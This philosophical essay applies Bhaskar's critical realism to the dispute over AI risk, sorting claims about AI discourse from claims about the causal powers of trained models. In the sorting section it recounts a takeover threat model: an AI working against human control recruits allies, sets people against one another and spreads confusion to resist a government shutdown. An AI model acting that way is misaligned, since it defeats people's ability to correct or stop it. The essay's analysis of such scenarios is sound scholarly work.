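# Critical realism's transitive and intransitive objects applied to AI risk

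## The two kinds of object and the dispute they are meant to settle

AI risk is the possibility of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), including harm that follows when people lose control of AI systems. People disagree about how likely the harm is and about what kind of thing the risk is. Some regard it as the product of a subculture, its funders and its stories. Others regard it as a fact about machines that would hold no matter who had noticed it or why. Critical realism, a philosophy of science that the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar (1944–2014) began in the 1970s, includes a distinction that seems to fit this disagreement. Bhaskar separated the *transitive objects* of knowledge, which are the theories, methods and established facts that people use to produce new knowledge, from its *intransitive objects*, which are the things the knowledge is about. If the history of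 talk about AI risk is transitive and the powers of AI systems are intransitive, each side may be right about something different, and much of the dispute may come from confusing the two kinds of object.

Bhaskar's 1975 book was about natural science, and no critical realist appears to have fully applied his distinction between transitive and intransitive objects to AI catastrophe. Applying it requires combining Bhaskar's definitions with AI literature written mostly without reference to him.

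### A subculture's story or a fact about machines

The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball replied in October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that journalists had hardly asked where such claims came from. He argued that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The real counter-argument, he wrote, is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

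Other critics look for the source in a smaller circle. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, picked out rationalists (a movement devoted to better reasoning), effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future). He noticed that they turn up everywhere among both the developers of AI and those sounding the alarm. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres focus instead on the ambition to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They trace it to a family of ideologies that they abbreviate as TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. The pattern may be older than any of these movements.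 In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) finds that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the early days of the field, and blames vague core assumptions, the worldviews of the people involved and opportunism.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic literature rather than news coverage. They searched two scholarly databases and narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. They found bold claims with little support, definitions of AI that rely heavily on comparison with people, and almost no discussion of the chips, money and politics that any future AI depends on.

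Paul Christiano takes the opposite view. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run things on Earth as humans do today, and that a person trying to stop them would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. That definition does not mention subcultures or funders, and if the claim is true, it is true because of what some machines are able and inclined to do.

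Those who hold this view often answer the critics without discussing machines. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) disputes the suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share price or to win favourable regulation. Alexander points out that experts with no company ties are as worried as those with them, and that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was already discussing the danger in a 62-page debate transcript of October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence against a corporate plot but, like the essays it answers, it concerns who believed what and when. Even if every item is correct, the evidence rebuts only a claim about motives and does not show what any AI system can do.

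Christiano's case shows how little this sort of evidence can settle. In October, Alexander listed Christiano among the people who had left OpenAI and kept warning about AI. By the time of the Toronto lectures, Christiano had joined the board of the company's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. A critic can cite the appointment as a sign of industry influence, and a defender can cite the years outside the company as a sign of sincerity, but the machines are the same either way.

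### Bhaskar's paradox and Darwin's materials

Bhaskar opened *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975) with what he saw as the central paradox of science. Knowledge is a social product, like cars or books. It depends on the people who make it, and it changes. Yet it is knowledge of things that people did not produce, such as the specific gravity of mercury or the way light travels. If humanity vanished, sound would still travel and heavy bodies would still fall, though nobody would know it. Bhaskar thought that a philosophy of science has to account for both facts, and that most philosophies account for one and neglect the other.

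Bhaskar's two terms name the two halves of the paradox. The transitive objects of knowledge are its raw materials, which are the established facts and existing theories, models and techniques that scientists use to make new knowledge. Bhaskar borrowed Aristotle's idea of a material cause, the stuff from which someone makes a thing, such as the bronze in a statue. The intransitive objects are what the knowledge is about, and they exist and act whether or not anyone knows about them.

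Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection illustrates the distinction. Darwin built it from materials available in Victorian England, including the recorded facts of natural variation, the theory of domestic selection (breeders change a stock of animals or plants by choosing which ones reproduce) and Thomas Malthus's theory that human population tends to outgrow the food supply. These materials are all transitive objects. Darwin used them to produce knowledge of a process that was too slow and complicated for anyone to watch and had been going on for millions of years before he was born. That process, natural selection itself, is the intransitive object, which Darwin could not have produced if his theory is correct.

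Bhaskar's distinction does not guarantee that a given theory has found a real intransitive object. Chemists and physicists once worked with a theory of caloric, a fluid they supposed to carry heat. The theory had transitive materials as respectable as those of Darwin's, but caloric does not exist. Someone who thinks theories of AI takeover are similarly mistaken can therefore accept the distinction without conceding anything about the risk. Such a critic is claiming that the supposed powers do not exist on the intransitive side, and would need evidence about AI systems to support that claim.

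Andrew Sayer's textbook *Realism and Social Science* (2000) adds two points. The first is that when astronomers gave up a flat earth for a round one, their transitive objects changed but the shape of the planet did not. The second is that rival theories must share an intransitive object, because two people who describe different things are not contradicting each other. The parties to the dispute over AI often don't share one. A historian of longtermism and an engineer who studies the behaviour of an AI system may both use the phrase "AI risk" without ever disagreeing, because the historian is describing a movement and the engineer is describing a machine.

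Sayer also remarks that theories and discourse belong to the social world, so they can become objects of study themselves. "Transitive" and "intransitive" are therefore names for roles in a particular inquiry. The 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed are transitive objects for anyone who uses them to think about AI. They were the intransitive object for Bareis and colleagues, because their contents were fixed before the review began and the reviewers could describe them well or badly. A history of AI risk talk is thus as much an inquiry into something real as a laboratory test is, though the two study different things.

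### What a thing can do and what happens

Bhaskar argued from the practice of experiment that science requires intransitive objects, and he used the same argument to reach a view of what those objects are like. On this view, which critical realists share, causes are *causal powers*, meaning what a thing is able to do because of its structure, whether or not it ever does it. This differs from an older view, usually credited to David Hume, that a cause is whatever an effect regularly follows. Sayer's example is an unemployed person, who is still able to work because of their body, upbringing and education. The *mechanism* is the structure or process in a thing that gives it its powers. For example, a bureaucracy can process many routine cases quickly because of its hierarchy, specialised staff and filing.

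A *tendency* is a causal power in operation, which other causes may block or mask. Louis Irwin's *WSCR Glossary*, a primer on Bhaskar's vocabulary, mentions a magnet that prevents something from falling. Gravity still pulls on the object, but the magnet holds it up. An observer who recorded only movements would miss both forces, because the object does not move.

Events occur in regular sequences when someone or something keeps other causes from interfering. Critical realists call this a *closed system*, and Sayer says it requires the thing that has the causal power to remain stable and its surroundings to remain constant. Laboratories exist largely to create these conditions. Irwin cautions that isolating a system in space is not enough, because a countervailing cause may be inside it. Almost everything outside the laboratory is an *open system*, in which one power can have several different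 results. Competition, for example, may lead a firm to innovate or drive it out of business. The same result can also come from several different powers, as when people lose their jobs for different reasons.

Knowing that something has a power is therefore not enough to forecast what will happen. The things that exist at a given moment enable and limit what can happen next, but in an open system they do not determine it. This matters to both sides of the AI dispute. The fact that no AI takeover has occurred does not by itself show that no AI system could cause one, because on Sayer's account what makes something happen has nothing to do with how many times people have seen it happen. Critical realists use the term *actualism* for the contrary assumption that there is nothing more to the world than the events that occur. But showing that some system has a dangerous power would not show that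 a catastrophe is coming or how probable it is, because that would depend on everything else in the open system, including what people do about the danger.

One worry about unexercised powers is that they are too easy to claim, since anyone can credit a machine, or any other object, with a hidden capacity to end the world. Critical realists answer that a claim about a power must rest on some feature of the object. Sayer asks what it is about an object that enables it to do what someone says it can do. Where the structure can't be observed, he accepts a causal criterion, under which an observable effect may justify belief in an unobservable entity if only that entity could explain the effect. For example, many linguists infer a generative grammar in the mind because speakers keep producing correct sentences they have never heard. The criterion limits claims about powers only loosely, because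 people can disagree about whether another explanation would do.

Bhaskar summed up the relation between powers, happenings and observations in three overlapping domains, which he called the real, the actual and the empirical.

| | Domain of the real | Domain of the actual | Domain of the empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | yes | | |
| Events | yes | yes | |
| Experiences | yes | yes | yes |

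The domain of the real includes all the mechanisms, events and experiences in the table. The actual includes only events and experiences, and the empirical only experiences. An experience belongs to all three domains, so "real" does not mean "more real" here. The scheme is useful because its empty cells allow for mechanisms that produce no events and events that no one experiences.

### Mistaking knowledge for its object

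Bhaskar thought that philosophers since Hume had repeatedly treated statements about what exists as if they were statements about what is known. He called this mistake the *epistemic fallacy*. For example, someone commits it by claiming that a distant planet has no mass until an astronomer measures it. Nobody would defend that claim, but the fallacy is usually harder to spot.

The literature on AI risk offers many opportunities to commit the epistemic fallacy. Bareis and colleagues write that the futures in their 81 papers "can neither be proven or disproven", so one can only ask how plausible they are. That is a defensible statement about the state of knowledge. It would be a fallacy to conclude from it that AI systems have no catastrophic powers, or that there is no fact about whether they have them. Bareis and colleagues draw neither conclusion. They recommend that researchers and regulators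 attend less to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now. Ball's essay comes closer to the fallacy. Its argument about framing concerns discourse, and cannot by itself support the headline's prediction that readers will not die from AI, which is a claim about the world.

The opposite error is the *ontic fallacy*, which Irwin explains as treating knowledge as direct contact with the thing known and forgetting the social work that went into producing it. Someone makes roughly this mistake if they hear a researcher at an AI company put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and treat the figure like a thermometer reading. The researcher's training, colleagues, employers and reading all helped shape that figure. Ball criticises this credulity in an audience that assumes the people who build the technology must know best, and a critical realist should agree with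 him on this point.

Critical realists usually state their position as three commitments held together. *Ontological realism* is the thesis that much of the world exists and acts independently of what anyone knows about it. *Epistemic relativism* is the thesis that people produce their knowledge at particular times, with the concepts and interests of those times, and that any of it may turn out to be wrong. The word "relativism" alarms some readers, but it does not mean that one belief is as good as another. The third commitment, *judgemental rationality*, rules that out: there can be good reasons to prefer one socially produced theory to another. (A summary that Margaret Archer and eight other scholars published in 2016 adds a cautious claim about the empirical study of values, which matters less for the present dispute.)

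Most of the difficulty lies in judgemental rationality, which requires reasons for preferring one account of AI systems over another. A person can be a realist about the systems and a relativist about talk of AI risk, and so concede something to each side, without knowing whom to believe. The reasons have to come from people who are themselves working with transitive objects. Constructivists, who hold that people make facts, categories or risks through social practice, doubt that anyone can get far enough outside a discourse to compare it with its object. Bhaskar's vocabulary does not resolve this doubt by itself, but it does show where an answer would have to come from.

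### A first sorting of the AI examples

In current AI, a *model* is a mathematical function that a computer runs to turn an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which output it gives for each input. *Training* is the automatic process that adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on a very large set of examples and tasks.

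The word "superintelligence" belongs on the transitive side. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name made it familiar, and writers have since defined it differently. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one by Torres defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that could far outperform every possible human in every cognitive domain. Another, by Leonard Dung, sets a lower standard for a dangerous system, which would need only to surpass people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and be reasonably competent in many others. If researchers adopted the looser standard in place of the stricter one, some system might come to count as superintelligent without any change to its weights.

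A risk taxonomy is a transitive object too. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single enormous event that an extremely powerful AI sets off. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions pile up and interact, weakening democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock starts a cascade of failures from which civilisation does not recover. Kasirzadeh made this distinction for a purpose, and another author could classify the risks differently. The processes she describes are intransitive, because whether AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions in this way does not depend on the taxonomy. Her accumulative case also shows that the intransitive objects of AI risk include much more than AI systems. The powers involved belong partly to banks, parliaments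 and news media, so a researcher who examined only the model would miss most of the mechanism.

The same goes for a *threat model*, a computer security term for an explicit account of who or what might do harm, and how. Christiano described one in Toronto, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. In his account, an AI system working against human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell a rogue AI from a government or company abusing AI. Christiano built this account from existing materials, including earlier alignment researchers' ideas and everyday knowledge of politics. It is a piece of theory, and would still be one if it were entirely true.

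The capabilities of a given set of weights are intransitive objects. Suppose a company has trained a model whose weights, run on suitable hardware with a suitable prompt and the right software tools, would enable it to find a serious flaw in a bank's computer system. While the weights sit unused on a disk, that power is real but neither actual nor empirical, like the ability to work of Sayer's unemployed person. When someone runs the model and it finds the flaw, the power is exercised and an event occurs in the domain of the actual. If an engineer reads the record of the run, the event also becomes empirical. If the engineer never opens the file, the model has still found the flaw, but a survey of everything engineers had noticed would omit this event.

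The conditions in that example are part of the claim. The same weights can do more with an internet connection than without one, so "what the model can do" is shorthand for what it can do in some stated setting. The power is still a matter of fact, because once someone has specified the setting, the weights and the surroundings determine what the model can do, and a whole profession could be wrong about it.

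Few sentences in the debate concern only one kind of object. Christiano's opening line uses a concept, "takeover", which he had to define for his audience. It also implies that AI systems have, or will soon have, the power to overcome human resistance, and that they will tend to use it. Finally, it makes a dated forecast about an open system that contains governments, companies and several billion people. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for another. A test that established the power would not show that AI systems tend to use it, and a good case for both would still not support a forecast of three years.

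The critics also make claims about both kinds of object. Bareis and colleagues spend most of their review on definitions, metaphors and omissions, which are features of a discourse. But they also cite David Thorstad's argument that the growth of machine intelligence will run into physical limits and resource shortages, and they themselves doubt that consciousness could emerge from more algorithmic performance. Those are claims about what machines can do or become, so evidence about chips or minds could overturn them, but evidence about what people in Silicon Valley read could not. The labels "transitive" and "intransitive" should therefore be applied to claims rather than to the people who make them, because sorting people would only repeat the dispute in new terms.

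The trained model's place among the intransitive objects is less secure than the rest of this arrangement. Bhaskar's examples in 1975 were mercury, light and natural selection, none of which humans had made. A model's weights are entirely a human product, trained largely on human writing, some of it about the dangers of AI. In 1979 Bhaskar revised his definition to include social objects, which depend on human activity and on some of the ideas people have about them. A trained model can count as an intransitive object only under a more complicated definition of this kind.

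## The argument from scientific experiments

Bhaskar argued that anyone who thinks scientific experiments make sense must already believe in intransitive objects and causal powers. If he was right, a person who accepts the result of any test on an AI system cannot consistently dismiss all talk of the system's causal powers. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades, though several of its critics accept most of its conclusions.

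The argument is *transcendental*, Immanuel Kant's term for reasoning that starts from something the other side accepts and works back to what must be true for it to be possible. Kant started from experience in general, whereas Bhaskar started from scientific experiments. Bhaskar argued that experiments make sense only if the world is a certain way, and that since they do make sense, the world is that way. He admitted that this final inference is trivial and that the whole difficulty is in establishing the "only if".

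### What experimenters make and what they find

Bhaskar spread the argument over several books. Dustin McWherter (2012), in *Reconstructing Bhaskar’s Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity*, assembled it into a single chain, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Experiments are an intelligible and important part of science, and people learn about causal laws from them.
2. Experimenters bring about the sequences of events that they observe.
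3. They do not bring about the laws that these sequences reveal.
4. They apply the laws outside the laboratory, where the same sequences often fail to occur.
5. A law is therefore something other than a regular sequence of events.
6. It must be something present both inside and outside the laboratory, even when its usual effect does not appear.
7. Only the tendencies of mechanisms fit that description, and these exist and act whether or not anyone observes them.

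Bhaskar argues against the *regularity theory* of laws, which extends Hume's view of causes. On this theory, a causal law is a pattern in which events of one type always follow events of another, with nothing underlying it.

An experiment on Ohm's law, which relates the current in a conductor to the voltage and the resistance, illustrates the problem. The experimenter wires a circuit, generates a current, keeps the resistance at suitable levels and makes sure that no stray magnetic field disturbs it. This work produces a regular series of readings, but it does not produce Ohm's law. If the law were nothing but the readings, someone could create a law of nature by wiring a circuit and break one by spoiling the experiment. Bhaskar pointed out that a "moderately clumsy research worker" can spoil the most careful experiment, and nobody thinks that such a person has overturned the laws of nature.

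Experimenters have to work to produce these sequences. If currents behaved as regularly in thunderstorms as they do on the bench, people could learn the law just by watching. McWherter concludes that the world outside the laboratory must be, to a significant extent, an open system. The solar system is a famous exception, since the planets repeat their paths without help, but even there the regularity can end without the law failing. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the Earth, its orbit would end, but nobody would say that Newton's laws of motion had failed.

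In an interview with Buch Hansen (2005), Bhaskar said that calling something a causal law assumes that it also operates outside the experimental set-up, and that anyone who misses this does not understand experiments. Galileo, on the traditional account, rolled metal spheres down inclined planes and found that bodies fall with uniform acceleration whatever their weight. Autumn leaves rarely fall like that, but people still apply the law to them and explain the difference by wind and air resistance. If the law were a regular sequence of events, falling leaves would refute it. On Bhaskar's account, a leaf has the same tendency to fall as a sphere, but wind and air resistance mask it.

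The last step is the weakest. Bhaskar needs something that links what happens in the laboratory to what happens outside it, and he argues by elimination that only mechanisms can do this. McWherter rules out one other candidate, the bare fact that some events follow others. Events follow one another when leaves fall as well as when spheres roll, so if that were the link, Galileo could have learned as much by watching leaves as by rolling spheres. But other candidates remain. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that a law is a relation between properties, which is neither a pattern of events nor a power belonging to a thing. Until someone rules out proposals like Armstrong's, Bhaskar has not shown that *only* powers make sense of experiments.

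### Whether regularities would do after all

A regularity theorist can treat Ohm's law as a general pattern rather than as the readings on the bench: whenever such a conductor has such a voltage across it, and nothing interferes, such a current flows. That pattern holds in both laboratories and thunderstorms. The experimenter brings about the conditions but does not create the pattern, just as someone who heats a pan of water does not create the fact that water boils when it gets hot enough. The clumsy colleague prevents the conditions from being met and so breaks no law. Bhaskar's complaint that regularity theorists turn scientists into lawmakers therefore does not apply to this version of the theory.

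David Lewis developed the most influential modern version. He took the laws to be the regularities that belong to the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and information. On this view, experiments have the obvious purpose of helping people find out which of the open world's tangled patterns are simple and general enough to belong in the summary.

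Critical realists can question the phrase "nothing interferes". An interference is presumably whatever stops the current from doing what it would otherwise do, which sounds like a description of a power. If the regularity theorist lists the interferences instead, the list may be endless. Alan Chalmers, whom McWherter cites, thinks that nothing people usually call a scientific law would qualify if laws had to be exceptionless connections between events. The regularity theorist can appeal to more basic physics, where the total force on a leaf, including the force from gusts, determines its acceleration at each moment. A critical realist will then ask what gravity is doing while the wind carries the leaf upwards.

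At this point both sides predict the same path for the leaf and disagree only about what explains it. Bhaskar's argument defeats the simple theory that laws are sequences of events like those seen in experiments. It makes the sophisticated theory look roundabout but falls some way short of refuting it.

### Two astronomers and one sun

Bhaskar also gave a shorter argument, from perception. Tycho Brahe believed the sun went round the earth, while Johannes Kepler believed the earth went round the sun. At dawn, Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away. Bhaskar wrote that for their experiences to differ, we must suppose that "there is something they both see", and that it exists apart from either man's experience of it.

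This argument works well against anyone who holds that each theory creates its own object, because they cannot explain how the two astronomers disagree. But people can be wrong about what kind of object they are discussing, as they were with caloric. Two researchers may read the same record of an AI system's output, and one may see a plot against its developers where the other sees an imitation of science fiction. Both see the same text, and a system did produce it, but that does not settle whether there is also a plot.

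### An order that people bring with them

In *Why Critical Realists Ought to be Transcendental Idealists*, Guus Duindam (2018) accepts that the argument from experiment works against Humeans but denies that it works against Kant. On Kant's view, people can know things only as they appear through human faculties. Those faculties impose space and time on whatever people perceive, and the human understanding supplies the concept of cause. Duindam compares this to looking at reality through glasses that nobody can take off.

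Kantians therefore distinguish two senses of "real". Something is *empirically real* if it is real given the conditions of human knowledge, and *transcendentally real* if it is wholly independent of them. The sun is empirically real. Tycho and Kepler can both see it, and disagree about it, because they share human forms of perception and deal with the same underlying reality. The sunrise example does not require either man to see the sun as it is in itself.

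Duindam raises the same objection to the argument from experiments. To apply a laboratory result elsewhere, an experimenter has to presuppose that experience is ordered in both places. But that order could come from the world as it is in itself or from the way human minds organise experience, and the success of experiments does not show which. So the argument establishes at most that mechanisms are empirically real, meaning that experimenters must assume them in the world they can experience, though the world may be different apart from that experience.

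Bhaskar thought that Kant's alternative would make experiments pointless, since people could work out the laws of nature by examining their own minds. Duindam replies that this misunderstands Kant. On Kant's account, someone who often sees sparks and wood followed by fire is entitled to ask whether the sparks and wood cause the fire, but still has to experiment to find out, and may discover that wet wood does not burn.

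In a later reply, McWherter objects that Duindam's position faces the old Kantian problem of the thing in itself. Kantians hold that nobody can know anything about things in themselves, yet they seem to know that such things exist and underlie appearances. Duindam's account of the sunrise looks vulnerable because in it both astronomers interact with one mind-independent reality, and interaction is causal. Still, a problem for Kant's view does not prove Bhaskar's. Duindam has found a gap in the argument, and closing it requires further reasons to think that the order is in the world.

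The gap hardly matters for AI risk. Duindam remarks that the answer to the transcendental question will not change the answers to scientific questions about how the objects of experience relate to one another. An AI system and a power grid are both objects of experience, so if the system can shut down the grid, it can do so on Kant's view as much as on Bhaskar's.

### From proof to best explanation

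Tuukka Kaidesoja (2009), in *Studies on Ontological and Methodological Foundations of Critical Realism*, objects to the method itself, saying that Kant's transcendental arguments are inseparable from Kant's idealism. Intuitively, if the mind supplies the order of experience, reflection on the mind might reveal that order, but it is much harder to see how reflection could reveal the structure of a world that doesn't depend on the mind. Kaidesoja thinks critical realists have never explained this.

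Arguments of this kind also have a poor record. *Bhaskar's core ideas* (2013), a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog Understanding Society, gives the example of Kant, who argued from the possibility of experience that space must obey Euclid's geometry. Mathematicians later found consistent geometries that Kant had not imagined, and general relativity uses one of them to describe physical space. Little's *Fallibilism and Ontology in Tuukka Kaidesoja's Critical Realist Social Ontology* also cites P. F. Strawson, who described a coherent world of experience with sounds in it but no space. A claim that experience, or experiment, is possible "only if" the world has some feature could be proved wrong by an alternative that nobody has thought of yet.

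Critical realists answer that they never claimed certainty. Bhaskar wrote that science need not have existed, and that his conclusion that the world must be structured depends on the fact that it does. In a postscript to the second edition, he conceded that transcendental arguments are fallible and claimed only that his theory was the one then known to be consistent with science. Ruth Groff, in *Tuukka Kaidesoja on Critical Realist Transcendental Realism*, adds that the argument is meant for people who regard experiments as a rational way to find out about real features of the world, not for *instrumentalists*, who treat theories as tools for prediction. Groff is content for critics who object to the name "transcendental" to pick another, since "nothing hangs on the terminology".

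Little is not satisfied, and he has a point. Almost every claim is fallible, including those of arithmetic and those about the French Revolution, but nobody should hold them all with equal confidence. Knowing that Bhaskar's conclusion is fallible doesn't tell us how likely it is to be wrong. Groff's condition also raises a problem. The Marxist theorist Alex Callinicos complained that Bhaskar starts from a disputable interpretation of what scientists do. McWherter tries to answer this by starting from minimal assumptions, but one of them is that experiments give people access to causal laws. A constructivist who thinks scientists manufacture facts in the laboratory will reject that assumption, and the argument gives such a person no independent reason to accept it.

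Kaidesoja proposes to naturalise the argument by treating it as fallible, like scientific reasoning. A philosopher first uses empirical studies of how scientists work to describe a successful scientific practice, then compares what rival philosophies imply about the world. Understanding Society's *Kaidesoja's naturalistic social ontology* (2013) quotes the scheme, which concludes that the world being a certain way is *currently* the best explanation of the practice's success. A better rival explanation, or a better description of the practice, could overturn this conclusion. The conclusion must also fit well-confirmed scientific theories, which Bhaskar's version did not require in the same way.

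Little thinks this route leads to much the same conclusions as Bhaskar's. Groff sees no appreciable difference between naturalised critical realism and the ordinary kind. Kaidesoja disagrees. In *Reclaiming Naturalized Critical Realism* (2017), he insists that he is challenging the theory's substance as well as its method.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can observe a power. Rom Harré and E. H. Madden, who developed a theory of causal powers around the same time as Bhaskar, thought that people can sometimes perceive a power in action. On Kaidesoja's reading, Bhaskar put powers in a realm that nobody can ever perceive. If people can observe only the effects of powers, and those effects are always mixed together in open systems, no one could test a claim about a particular power, except perhaps in experimental physics and chemistry.

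That would be a serious defect in a theory applied to AI catastrophe, where the claims are about open systems and very hard to check. Two points make it less serious. Groff argues that Bhaskar's powers exist in the things that have them, whether or not they show, and not in some other realm. And perfect isolation is seldom necessary. Andrew Collier, one of Bhaskar's expositors, observed that an experimenter who cannot remove an interfering mechanism can sometimes measure how much it contributes and allow for it. Dave Elder-Vass, in *Of Babies and Bathwater*, takes a position between the two camps. Like Kaidesoja, he keeps the argument for causal powers and drops its transcendental framing, but he objects that Kaidesoja also discards the *transfactual* aspect of powers, their capacity to operate beyond the events that actually occur. Without that aspect, people could learn little from testing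 a power about what happens after the test.

There is still a good but revisable argument that things have powers, that experiments can reveal these powers, and that they continue to exist after the experiment ends. It no longer has a claim to necessity, and it was never meant to persuade people who doubt that experiments discover anything.

### What tests on AI systems require

Applying the argument to AI requires a weaker claim than the one Bhaskar tried to prove. The claim is that a trained model, in a given setting, is disposed to produce some outputs rather than others, that tests can reveal some of these dispositions, and that the model has them even when nobody is testing it. A Kantian can accept this as a claim about empirical reality. A regularity theorist can accept it because the computer applies the same arithmetic to the same weights every time, so the regularities of the hardware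 determine how the model would respond to an untried prompt. Many systems choose partly at random among possible outputs, and their dispositions are sets of probabilities. Critical realists, Kantians and regularity theorists can therefore all investigate whether a model can break into a bank without first settling what laws of nature are.

The weaker claim still matters. A company that tests a model before releasing it assumes that the result is evidence about the model after release, since otherwise it would have no reason to run the test. A sceptic who cites a model's failure on some task as proof that AI is overrated makes the same assumption. Neither can then say that claims about what models can do are *only* discourse, though both can still doubt any particular claim.

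Even Bhaskar's full argument shows at most that it is reasonable to apply some laboratory results outside the laboratory, not whether a particular result carries over. Galileo's spheres keep their disposition to fall when they leave the inclined plane, because nothing about the move alters it. With an AI model, the instructions, the software tools and the people all change between test and use, and a tester may have measured a disposition that matters only under the test's instructions. Whether it also matters under other conditions is an empirical question about that model and those conditions.

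Critical realism can be applied to AI risk without assuming that AI as such has causal powers. Little argues that an organisation's causal powers come from the rules and practices it happens to have, and that it may not keep those powers when the rules and practices change. Trained models are similar, because further training changes the weights, and a power that one version had may be missing or much greater in the next. A claim that "AI" has some dangerous power is therefore shorthand for a claim about particular systems, unless someone can show that a whole class of them shares the structure responsible.

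One of Bhaskar's premises needs rewording for AI. He took it as obvious that experimenters do not produce what their experiments reveal, and this is obvious for Ohm's law. But the company testing a model has often trained it too, and so has produced the thing that has the disposition. The premise holds only in the narrower form that the test does not create the disposition it reveals, even if the training did.

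## Whether a trained model is independent of what is said about it

Bhaskar's 1975 definition of an intransitive object excludes all AI systems because people make them. People also train these systems on human writing, some of it about AI, so what was said about AI in the past may have helped shape today's models. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to treat talk about AI as separate from AI itself.

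The 1975 definition is hard to apply to a trained model partly because it covers both where a thing comes from and how it works. If everyone vanished overnight while a server kept running a model on a queue of stored prompts, the model would respond just as it would have with people around, until the power failed. People made the model, but it does not need them from one minute to the next. It therefore falls between mercury, which is independent of people in both respects, and a conversation, which depends on them in both. Bhaskar's early examples give little guidance about such cases.

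### What Bhaskar changed in 1979

Bhaskar's second book, *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), gives more guidance, though it is about societies rather than machines. Naturalism here is the view that people can study society scientifically in much the same sense as nature. The economist Hans Ehrbar reproduces the chapter on societies, with a commentary, in *Annotations to Bhaskar's Possibility of Naturalism*. Near the start of the chapter, Bhaskar distinguishes a magnet from a physicist's idea of it. Only the magnet moves iron filings. The idea is a product of science and culture and exists only in thought, but few people would conclude that the magnet also exists only in thought.

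Society is a harder case because people's ideas are part of how it works. People can buy bread with a banknote only while they and the shopkeepers have some idea of what paying is. Bhaskar accepted this and listed three ways in which social structures differ from natural ones. Social structures do not exist apart from the activities they govern, or apart from people's conceptions of what they are doing, and they may last only for a certain time or in certain places.

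Bhaskar argued, however, that people can only reproduce or alter society, not simply create it, because everyone is born into an existing language and economy. Marriages keep the nuclear family going, he remarked, though people do not marry for that purpose. People can also misunderstand or fail to notice the structures they sustain, much as fluent speakers often cannot state the rules of their grammar.

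Social scientists are also part of what they study. Their theories can change how people behave, and events in society affect which theories they produce. Bhaskar called this mutual influence between the making of knowledge and the making of its object *causal interdependence*. He distinguished it from *existential intransitivity*, which means that once an object exists, "however it has been produced", its existence and properties do not depend on the act of investigating it, even if the investigation goes on to change it radically. Bhaskar thought existential intransitivity was a condition of any investigation, whereas causal interdependence may or may not occur in a given case.

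An opinion poll can influence the voting intentions it measures and still report them wrongly. Suppose a pollster asks people on Monday how they intend to vote and publishes the result on Tuesday, and by Thursday some of them have changed their minds because of it. They already had intentions on Monday, and the pollster could have reported those wrongly. Anyone who claims that the poll changed people's minds has to assume that those intentions existed before the result was published.

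Bhaskar associated a typical error with each idea. Positivists, who model social science on the search for regularities in nature, tend to ignore interdependence. Followers of *hermeneutics*, who regard social science as the interpretation of meanings, tend to overlook intransitivity. Both errors are easy to make about AI. The positivist error is to treat a model's test score like the boiling point of a liquid, as if nothing people write could affect the next model's score. The hermeneutic error is to conclude that, because the model was trained on human stories, the stories are all there is to investigate.

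### How the meaning of "intransitive" shifted

Richards (2017), in *On the Intransitive Objects of the Social (or Human) Sciences*, finds the change of 1979 already under way in the 1975 book. Bhaskar began with a world without people, but his main argument, the one from experiments, relied on the difference between causal laws and patterns of events. That argument needs only objects that stay the same whether or not a scientist discovers them, which is a weaker requirement than a world without people. In the book's last chapter Bhaskar turned to social science and mentioned the mass unemployment of the 1930s, which drove John Maynard Keynes to revise economic theory. Richards takes this unemployment, which could not have existed without people, as perhaps Bhaskar's first example of an intransitive object in social science.

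Richards identifies a further step, to objects that have been partly shaped by the study of them. In his example, economic theory has helped to shape the markets, banks and other institutions that economists study. "Intransitive" then covers both the density of mercury, which no theory has altered, and a central bank, whose staff may have learned their jobs from the textbooks that describe it. Using one word for both is reasonable if the point is that an investigator can be wrong about either. But readers who still associate the word with mercury may take an "intransitive" model to be more natural and harder to alter than the revised definition implies.

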